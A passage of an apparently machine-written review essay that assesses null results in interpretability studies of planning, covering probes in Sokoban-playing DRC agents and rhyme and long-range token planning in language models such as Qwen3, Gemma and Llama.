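It is a little too cautious for the redesigned experiment. Sion also writes that a sensitive and well-powered null must be allowed to count against a specific hypothesis, and this one counts against the hypothesis that the unchosen continuation is about as readable from the last token as the chosen one. A fair statement would be: "In worlds where Gemma-4-31B-it chose correctly and the deciding rules came after the names, a low-rank bilinear probe at layer 40 of the last prompt token beat chance by less than six points on the unchosen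 continuation."

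## Why did a probe for future actions do poorly in a Sokoban agent that plans?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the game well. They found strong evidence that it plans, but a probe for future actions did poorly.

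The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a search program or a model of the game, and it solves 97.3% of new levels. It has three layers, which run three times before each move. For every square of the 8 × 8 grid, each layer keeps 32 numbers in a memory called the cell state and outputs another 32.

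### A plan made of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state for that square, so they have 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 games (106,600 moves) and tested them on 1,000 games on other levels (25,700 moves).

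For most squares the answer is "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore report F1 scores. The F1 score for an answer is the harmonic mean of its precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) and its recall (the fraction of true cases it finds). The table shows the average F1 score over the five answers, with the range across the three layers.

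| Target | Squares the probe reads | F1 from the network | F1 from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 1 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is weak because its only input is what is on that square, such as a wall or a box. Adding the neighbouring squares to its input doubles its score, but it still does much worse than a probe that uses the network's activations at one square.

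Interventions provide stronger evidence that the agent chooses its route using the directions that the probe decodes. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors of similar length. In levels with a short and a long route for a box, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

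### The probe for timed actions

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues tested another way the agent might plan, by storing a timed list of actions, such as left in one step, left in two and up in three. They trained linear probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Since the action depends on the whole board, each probe took as input all 64 squares of a layer's cell state, which gave it 64 × 32 × 5 = 10,240 weights.

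These probes beat linear probes on the raw board, but not by a large margin. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent the timed actions linearly. They consider this enough to falsify the hypothesis that the agent plans by listing actions to carry out in order.

The probes for future actions read every square, covered three layers and ten distances, and learned from more than 100,000 moves, yet they did little better than probes that saw only the board. If this had been the only experiment published, a reader might reasonably have concluded that the agent chooses each move by rules of thumb about the present position. That would have been a false negative, because a probe with 160 weights can read the agent's route from the same cell states.

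### Why a linear probe cannot follow the arrows

The two results are compatible because the labels describe the same plan in different terms. Each arrow in the grid below shows the direction the agent will be moving when it next enters that square.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | agent | → | → |
| b | ↑ | → | ↓ |
| c | ← | ← | ↓ |

The agent will move right, right, down, down, left, left, up and right. A probe that reads one square at a time can find the arrow for every move. The fifth action is left, and its arrow is on square c2. Two moves later the agent is on a3, and the fifth action from there is up, whose arrow is on b1. Neither arrow has changed, but a probe for the fifth action now has to use the arrow on b1 instead of the one on c2.

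To find the fifth action, a probe has to start at the agent's position and follow the arrows for five squares. A linear probe can't do this because it adds up a separate contribution from each square. The arrow on c2 adds the same amount to the score for "left" wherever the agent is. The earlier compass labels caused the same problem.

A simplified case shows how much this lowers a probe's accuracy. Suppose the network has a perfect plan in which the fifth action is always left or right, and the arrow for that action is on one of k squares, depending on where the agent is. Each square is equally likely to be the right one, and the arrows on the k squares point left or right independently. The best linear probe follows the majority of the arrows. It is right 75% of the time when k is 2, 64% when k is 9 and 58% when k is 25, compared with 50% for guessing.

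One would therefore expect a small positive margin from a map of arrows. Bush and colleagues explain their own margin similarly, suggesting that the probes infer a little about future actions from the arrows. They add that the map may contain several planned paths, and that it is usually unclear which the agent will follow first.

### How strong is the case against a timed list?

The experiment's biggest gap is its lack of a nonlinear probe. The agent could store a timed list of actions in a form that a linear probe can't decode. A probe with one small hidden layer might not find the fifth action either, because following five arrows means combining a position with an arrow five times in a row. A small convolutional network would suit the task better, since each layer could move a marker one square along the route.

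In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran a similar test on another DRC agent, trained for only 25 million steps. Their predictor combined a convolutional network with a three-layer transformer and learned from up to 50,000 moves. It had to predict all of the next five actions correctly. Adding the agent's hidden states to the current board and action gave a "moderate improvement". On MuZero, an agent with an explicit search program, the predictor's accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when it was also given the search program's plan.

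Chung and colleagues leave open whether the DRC's hidden states contain a plan or are just easier to learn from than the raw board. Prediction also improved moderately for an agent they classify as non-planning, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss. Even a large improvement would not have shown that the hidden states contain a timed list of future actions, because a predictor this powerful might work out the actions by following the arrows itself.

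A better baseline for the probe would be the action found by a short program that follows the decoded arrows from the agent's position. Conditional probing would then measure whether the cell state adds anything to that baseline. If it did, the agent would store something about its later actions beyond the decoded route. If a capable probe found no gain, the small margin in the original experiment would no longer suggest a partial list of future actions.

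The test set was probably large enough. Even if each game counted as only one independent item, 1,000 games would give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But Bush and colleagues did not say in advance by how much a probe must beat the baseline to count as evidence for a timed list. Their probes did beat it, so the result can't be treated as null without such a threshold.

The search covered every square and all three layers, but only the cell state after the last of the three runs. It left out the layers' outputs, where later work on a similar agent found some information about timing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC's outputs one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer outputs for each square, viewed across all squares. Eight of the 96 channels represented the agent's immediate next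 action, which is unsurprising because the network has to produce that action. Changing these channels altered the action about 99% of the time.

Some channels represented moves up to about ten steps away, and others represented later moves. When two boxes were due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel held the second move until the first was over. That agent therefore distinguishes earlier moves from later ones, but much more coarsely than a list with one entry per step would.

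The arrow probes are a partial positive control because they show that linear probes with the same training settings can find future variables in this network, but not that a probe reading a whole layer could find a list of future actions by time step. Bush and colleagues could have tested this by planting an artificial list in the cell state and measuring the weakest signal the probe could detect.

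So "falsified" is too strong a word for what the experiment shows about a timed list. It would be safer to conclude that linear probes on any one layer's cell state predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than linear probes on the board do.

Still, a timed list is less likely than the probe result alone would suggest, because Bush and colleagues also found that the agent has a map of its route and showed that this map steers it. An agent with such a map has less need for a separate list. Bush and colleagues never treat the weak probe result as evidence that the agent does not plan.

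### Other weak probes in DRC agents

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and also found that probes could predict its future moves. Several of their other probes did poorly, and they drew a different conclusion from each.

One probe tested whether the agent was currently doing what Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing, which is walking in a circle without touching a box. The agent sometimes does this, usually near the start of a level. Pacing seems to give the network more time to plan, since making the agent wait for six steps first removed about 75% of the early circles. The probe had an F1 score of 0.31, compared with 0.128 for always predicting yes. Taufeeque and colleagues take this to suggest that the network does not represent whether the agent is pacing.

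The scores don't support that conclusion very well. If a fraction p of steps are part of a circle, always answering yes has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), so p was about 6.8%. A probe with equal precision and recall would be right in 31% of the cases where it answered yes, or about 4.5 times as often as chance, which is a weak signal. The training data also left out the first five steps of every level, and most circles began in those steps on the levels where the researchers counted them.

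The probe's target is also a problem. The agent could pace because its plan is unfinished, without representing that it is walking in a circle. A probe for whether the plan is about to change would test this explanation more directly.

Another probe, for "possible box directions", reached about 30% accuracy. Taufeeque and colleagues draw no conclusion from this score. They also give no baseline, so we can't tell how far the score is from chance, and it can't count as evidence that the network doesn't represent these directions.

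The most important weak result came from Taufeeque and colleagues' search for a representation of each plan's value. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of its future reward, but probes that read single squares explained 41% to 79%. The researchers could not see the values of different plans in the single-square probes' predictions. Partly for this reason, they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

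But these probes were trained to predict a single number for the whole board. That training does not teach a probe to distinguish one plan's value from another's, so the failure to find separate values was weak evidence that the agent does not represent them.

Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the same network's channels and connections directly and found that it can hold competing routes for a box at once. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a route and remove it. Where two routes leave the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

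Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of these activations to a value function, a measure of how good each move is. The comparison is loose, because the activations do not directly represent how much worse a longer route is. Even so, the network uses their strength to choose between plans, a mechanism the earlier probes missed.

In 2024, changing the activations with the probe for the agent's direction redirected the agent in only 20.7% of cases, even when any alternative direction counted as a success. Taufeeque and colleagues inferred that the agent relies mainly on its plans for boxes and uses its own planned direction as a secondary guide. The later study changed the agent-movement channels directly, which raised the success rate to 53.2%. According to that study, the probe had also given weight to channels merely correlated with the plan, so intervening with it underestimated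 how much the agent uses its planned direction.

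## Do null results for language models meet the standard?

A Sokoban agent has four possible moves, so a probe for its later moves has few possible outputs. Models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families have vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, so a probe that predicts a later token is much harder to train, and its failure is harder to interpret.

### The token eight positions ahead

Ma and Rui tested whether three language models represent later tokens in ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and had each model continue them, always choosing its most probable token. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 passages to predict the token k positions ahead, then tested it on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the five the probe ranked highest.

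Probe accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than word frequencies at any layer. Ma and Rui conclude that "planning-compatible representations are not a generic property of the residual stream" (the models' hidden states).

The test used about 21,000 tokens, and Ma and Rui give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is correct only if the tokens are independent. About 105 tokens come from each passage, so their results may be correlated. If the correlation within a passage is 0.1, the 21,000 tokens give about as much precision as 1,840 independent ones, and the margin is about 1.7 points. That is still narrow enough to exclude a large average gain.

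The bigger problem is training. The probe has one output for every token in the vocabulary, which gives it a huge number of weights.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Numbers in hidden state | Weights in probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 5,120 | 778 million |
| Gemma-3-27B | 262,208 | 5,376 | 1,410 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1,051 million |

If the training passages are as long as the test passages, they provide about 105,000 examples, so the Gemma probe has more than 13,000 weights per example. In that case, at least 60% of Gemma's vocabulary cannot appear as a correct answer in training. When a token appears only once, the probe has to fit that token's 5,376 weights from a single example. The probe has a quarter of a million possible answers, and a shortage of training data can cause even a probe with two possible answers to miss a real signal.

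A smaller probe would help. Kim and Lee's linear map predicts a later hidden state and passes it through the model's own output layer. A similar map for Gemma-3-27B would need 5,376², or 28.9 million, weights, which is 49 times fewer. It could also predict tokens that never appeared in its training data.

Training a linear probe to predict the next token from the last hidden state, using the same 1,000 passages, would also show how much the shortage matters. Because each model always generated its most probable token, its own output layer predicts the next token perfectly from that state. The output layer is linear apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which token ranks highest, so a linear probe could in principle be right 100% of the time. If the trained probe scores well below 100%, the difference shows how much readable information the training failed to capture.

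Scoring only the five best guesses can also miss information. Suppose a hidden state raises the probability that "rabbit" comes eight tokens later from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The five best guesses might still be "the", "of", "and", a comma and a full stop, so accuracy would not change, but log loss would fall by 6.6 bits whenever the word was "rabbit".

Averaging over positions can also hide a plan stored at only a few of them, as in the earlier rhyme example.

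Ma and Rui's more successful couplet probes are a partial positive control, because they were trained on only about 1,000 examples, one per couplet. Their success shows that a probe with a billion weights can learn from little data if the signal is strong and there are few possible answers. It does not show that such a probe could detect a weak signal spread over thousands of words. For a closer comparison, Ma and Rui could have predicted the last word of the second line in unrhymed pairs of lines, with the same distance and number of examples.

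Ma and Rui included the general-text experiment mainly as a negative control, to check that their probes don't predict distant tokens in just any text. It serves that purpose reasonably well. As evidence of absence, it shows only that linear probes trained on 1,000 passages did not beat word frequencies, on average over positions, at including the token eight positions ahead among their five best guesses.

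### Why a gap of zero does not mean no information

Ma and Rui also trained probes on couplets to predict the last word of the second line, once from the line break and once from the first token of the second line. For each model, they reported the largest difference in accuracy between the two positions at any layer.

The line break had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and in every Gemma-3 model, where it ranged from 11 points with one billion parameters to 38 points with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ma and Rui conclude that planning-compatible representations at the line break emerge as models get larger.

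By their definition, a position has such a representation only if a probe predicts the later word substantially better there than at other positions. A difference of zero can therefore mean different things, as these invented scores show.

| What the network does | Accuracy at line break | Accuracy at next token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents nothing about the later word | 3% | 3% | 0 |
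| Chooses the word at the line break and carries it forward | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Chooses the word at the line break and leaves it there | 45% | 5% | 40 |

The second network plans at the line break just as much as the third. To distinguish the second network from the first, a researcher has to compare each position with a baseline, not with another position. The best baseline would receive the last word of the first line, since that word already limits the possible rhymes. Conditional probing could then measure what the line break adds to that baseline.

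The intervals are also wide. With 200 test couplets and accuracies near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points if the two probes make unrelated mistakes. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The two probes probably fail on many of the same couplets, which would allow a narrower interval, but Ma and Rui did not record which couplets each probe got right.

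Taking the largest difference across layers tends to exaggerate the advantage. This makes the 11-point advantage in the smallest Gemma-3 model less certain, but it doesn't weaken the null results. Those results are evidence against a very large advantage for the line break in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but they provide little evidence about whether those models represent the later word.

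### Information that a model does not use

The same study has a different kind of null result, about whether the models use the information at the line break. It comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Ma and Rui replaced hidden states with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the states at every layer of one position.

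| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's states | New rhyme after replacing the line break's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |

Probes could predict the rhyme word from the line break in all three large models. This is consistent with the near-zero effects in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because a probe can decode information at a position even if the model doesn't later use it from that position.

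This null result has two good positive controls. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the line break can change a rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the models that gave the null result, replacing the last word has an effect, so the method works in them. The second control fails in Qwen3-0.6B, where replacing the last word had almost no effect, so the low figure for the line break is little evidence about where that model represents the rhyme.

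Qwen3-32B seems to read the rhyme directly from the last word. Replacing the last word's hidden state worked at every layer, even late ones, when the line break could already have copied the original rhyme. This makes it less likely that the model uses both positions and that the original rhyme at the last word outweighed the new one at the line break.

The main weakness is the small number of couplets. Each percentage comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of only five pairs of prompts. In four of the smaller models, replacing the line break never produced the new rhyme. But when none of five pairs shows an effect, the share of all pairs that would show one could be as high as 45% (the 95% upper limit).

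Ma and Rui nearly got a false null result when they looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. Replacing the top two or three together, ranked by attention to the last word, also did almost nothing. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. A researcher who tested heads only one at a time might have concluded that attention heads do not carry the rhyme.

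Ma and Rui's conclusion that the other models rely on the rhyme word throughout fits their evidence. That evidence doesn't rule out planning in those models, since a model could use the sound stored at the last word to prepare for its rhyme well before reaching it.

### Probes that read every position at once

*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a null result from much larger probes, although it calls the result "inconclusive". The experiment used a 24-layer model with more than 300 million parameters, trained on sequences from a formal grammar. Each probe had two layers and received the hidden states from every layer of the model at every prompt position. For each later position, separate probes predicted the token and the model's final hidden state.

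The token probes clearly outperformed random guessing only for the immediate next token. The hidden-state probes had similar errors at every distance. The paper attributes these results to the very large inputs and outputs.

That explanation is plausible. The prompts had 8 to 24 tokens, and the researchers padded shorter ones with zeros. A full input therefore had 24 × 24 × 1,024 = 589,824 numbers, so a probe with 100 hidden units would need about 59 million weights in its first layer. If the zeros came at the end, the position of the most recent token also varied with prompt length, and the probe would have had to learn to read it separately at each position.

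The paper also claims that these results set an upper limit on what linear probes could extract, because a linear probe is a special case of a multi-layer one. This is true of the best possible probes, but a trained linear probe on the last few positions might well have done better, because it would have had far fewer weights to learn.

The probes and the paper's own measure can be compared only on the grammar task, where they partly agree. The measure also fell quickly on that task, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens later. It stayed high only on path-finding, for which the paper reports no such probes. The paper therefore does not show that probes missed long-range planning that its measure detected.

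The paper validated its measure on artificial pairs of variables whose mutual information was known. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly, even when many unrelated prompts shared a label. This is a good positive control for comparisons, but the two-layer probes had no such control. Their success on the next token shows only that they could find an easy target.

The ranking test also doesn't establish what the measure returns when there is nothing to find. Estimates of mutual information from counts are too high on average, because unrelated codes coincide unevenly by chance. For codes with K₁ and K₂ possible values and N pairs, the excess is roughly

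(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With the 256 and 64 values used in this experiment, the excess is about 0.12 bits for 100,000 pairs and 0.012 for a million. The paper's appendix gives the error the opposite sign, so its proposed correction would double the excess instead of removing it. This hardly matters with enough pairs, but with too few, a small value at a long distance could be an artefact of the estimate, and a researcher should not use it to show that a probe missed something.

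It is therefore right to call these probe results inconclusive. The researchers could learn more by training smaller probes on the path-finding task, where there is a signal to find.

### Plans for a whole document

Pochinkov and colleagues looked for much broader plans in Llama-3.2-3B. They had the model write up to a million texts and used a larger model to summarise each one as a short outline. They then trained a linear map from the hidden states at the end of the prompt to a vector representing the outline. SONAR, a system that turns text into 1,024 numbers and back, converted the map's predictions into words.

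A language model judged how well these decoded outlines matched the real ones. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model either does not plan at this scale or does not make the plan linearly readable, and they suggest their other experiments favour the first explanation.

The experiments described earlier provide little support for this. They used a 42-layer network and Gemma-2-9B, not Llama-3.2-3B. Their texts were only two paragraphs long, so they did not need much of an outline.

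The study does have a partial positive control. Pochinkov and colleagues used the same kind of map on the hidden states between two paragraphs, and 76% of the decoded texts were at least in a field related to the next paragraph's subject, compared with 4% of texts the model generated from a blank prompt. By a separate similarity measure, the decoded paragraphs were about as close to the real ones as text generated from the real paragraphs' first five tokens.

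An outline may be harder to decode than a paragraph for reasons unrelated to planning, because SONAR has to fit up to five points and their subpoints into the same 1,024 numbers it uses for a paragraph. Passing the true outlines through SONAR and back would show how much detail is kept when nothing has to be predicted. Pochinkov and colleagues instead compare against outlines that another model wrote from the finished texts, which measures how closely two outlines of the same text agree.

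The prompts also weaken the positive part of the result. They named the type of text, its title and the topics to include, so a map could recover the general subject from the prompt alone. A baseline that predicted the outline from the prompt would show whether the hidden states added anything, though recovering the missing details would be the more interesting test.

Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that negative results can't rule out plans their methods can't decode. With so many texts, a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the negative results. They are fair evidence that one linear map at one position recovers few details of the outline, but only weak evidence that the model has no outline.

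### Do small models improvise?

An earlier null result came from a different method. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine considered two reasons why a hidden state might help with later tokens. The model might compute something now because it will be useful later (pre-caching), or the information that helps with the present token might happen to help with later ones too (breadcrumbs). To distinguish these, they trained models without rewarding computation at earlier positions for helping at later ones. Nainani and colleagues summarise the study as finding little signal in small models and a modest one in larger models, so it is a poor basis for claims about today's much larger models.

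Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes. They looked for features that meet two conditions. First, a specific later token must be among the tokens the feature promotes most. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues call improvisation their "working hypothesis" for this couplet, but their summary states it as a finding.

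The method has a positive control showing that it can detect some plans in the same model. Among 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and did not classify the other 36 as either. But the plans it found were for particular tokens, such as "sort" or "2". A plan for a rhyme could be a plan for a sound, and this control does not show that the method would detect one.

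Nainani and colleagues found that features for sounds, such as "/t/" and "/et/", contributed to "habit" in the carrot couplet. They interpret these features as local cues that help select the rhyme at the end. But a feature for a sound might not rank "habit" among its top tokens, so their first condition could exclude it even if it guided the whole line.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that separate features in Qwen-3 models represent the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme. A search for features that name the whole word could miss both.

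In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Nainani and colleagues. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of planning in all of them. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 first lines and averaged the hidden states at the last word and at the line break. They used the difference between the averages for two sounds as a direction to add to a single hidden state in a new couplet.

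Adding this direction at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's result for the same model.

This alone does not show planning in Nainani and colleagues' sense. A model that improvises still has to use information about the required rhyme sound when it reaches the end of the second line. If an intervention has changed the representation of that sound at the last word of the first line, a model that improvises will switch rhymes too.

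Maar and colleagues' second test is more informative. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining fragment. If the model had ignored the rhyme until the last word, its completions should fit the original rhyme no more often than chance would predict. In every model, they fit it more often.

The first line's topic could cause some of this effect, since lines that end in "night" may lead to different subjects from lines that end in "rain". The steered couplets address this because their first lines were written for the original sound. Their fragments still led to the new sound almost as often as fragments of unsteered couplets led to their own sounds, so the plan must have influenced some words before the rhyme, though perhaps only the last few. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the information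 usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

The studies disagree partly because they use "planning" for different things.

| Study | What the network must represent early | What this must affect |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific later token | The next token, a token in between and the later token |
| Maar and colleagues | A property of the later word, such as its sound | The later word and the words that lead up to it |
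| Ma and Rui, in their patching experiment | The rhyme, at a particular position | The rhyme at the end of the line |

A model might represent the sound "-ight" and use it to guide its last few words without selecting "light" or "night" in advance. This would be planning by Maar and colleagues' definition, but could be improvising by Nainani and colleagues'. Ma and Rui's test would find a plan at the line break only if the model used rhyme information from that position.

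Some real disagreement may remain, since Maar and colleagues report effects on earlier words even in models smaller than Gemma-2-2B, while Nainani and colleagues saw none in the carrot couplet. But the first result is an average over thousands of lines and the second comes from a single line, and a model could prepare for its rhyme in some lines and not in others. "A crunchy habit" looks improvised, since "crunchy" follows naturally from the carrot but does little to set up "habit". Running Maar and colleagues' completion test on a few hundred couplets written by Gemma-2-2B would show whether that line is typical.

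Results for larger models are also mixed. Hanna and Ameisen find that Qwen-3 models plan forward, because features for the rhyme at the end of the first line influence the later word. But they report "a lack of strong backward planning", meaning that these features do little to shape the words in between. Maar and colleagues found an above-chance effect on those words, also in Qwen3 models. An effect can be above chance but weak, so the two findings may describe the same small effect. To settle the question, the researchers would have to agree in advance how large an effect on the words in between counts as planning.

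The models' ability to rhyme also matters. Even with 14 billion parameters, the Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words with matching vowels. When a model fails to rhyme, it is unsurprising to find no plan for a rhyme. Studies that report a null result about planning in rhymes should therefore include only couplets that the model completes successfully, or report the others separately.

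### How the null results compare

The table applies the six requirements to six of these results. For experiments without a probe, the first requirement is that the method could detect the forms a plan might plausibly take. Ma and Rui's patching experiment comes closest to meeting all six requirements, but only for a claim about whether the model uses a plan at one position. None of the probing results has a positive control as close to its target as the one in Sion's redesigned experiment, which was the chosen path.

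| Null result | Capable method | Enough data | Search over sites | Controls and baselines | Positive control | Conclusion no wider than the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui: token eight positions ahead | Partly met: linear only | Not met: 1,000 training passages | Partly met: all layers, but averaged over positions | Partly met: word frequencies only | Partly met: rhymes, a strong signal | Not met |
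| Ma and Rui: line break no better than next token | Partly met: linear only | Not met: 200 test couplets | Partly met: all layers, few positions | Not met: compares two positions that may both hold the rhyme | Partly met: larger models | Partly met: true by their definition of planning-compatible |
| Ma and Rui: replacing the line break | Met | Partly met: five pairs of prompts | Partly met: all layers, one position at a time | Met | Met, except in the smallest Qwen3 models | Met |
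| *Internal Planning in Language Models*: two-layer probes | Partly met: very large inputs | Unclear | Met: all layers and prompt positions together | Partly met: random guessing | Partly met: next token only | Met: "inconclusive" |
| Pochinkov and colleagues: outlines | Partly met: linear only | Probably met | Not met: one position | Partly met: the prompt already names the subject | Partly met: next paragraph | Partly met: leans towards absence but admits the limits |
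| Nainani and colleagues: rhymes in Gemma-2-2B | Partly met: may miss plans for a sound | Not met: one couplet | Partly met: only features that help explain the next token | Partly met: compares output with and without each feature | Partly met: programming tasks | Partly met: a hypothesis in the text, a finding in the summary |
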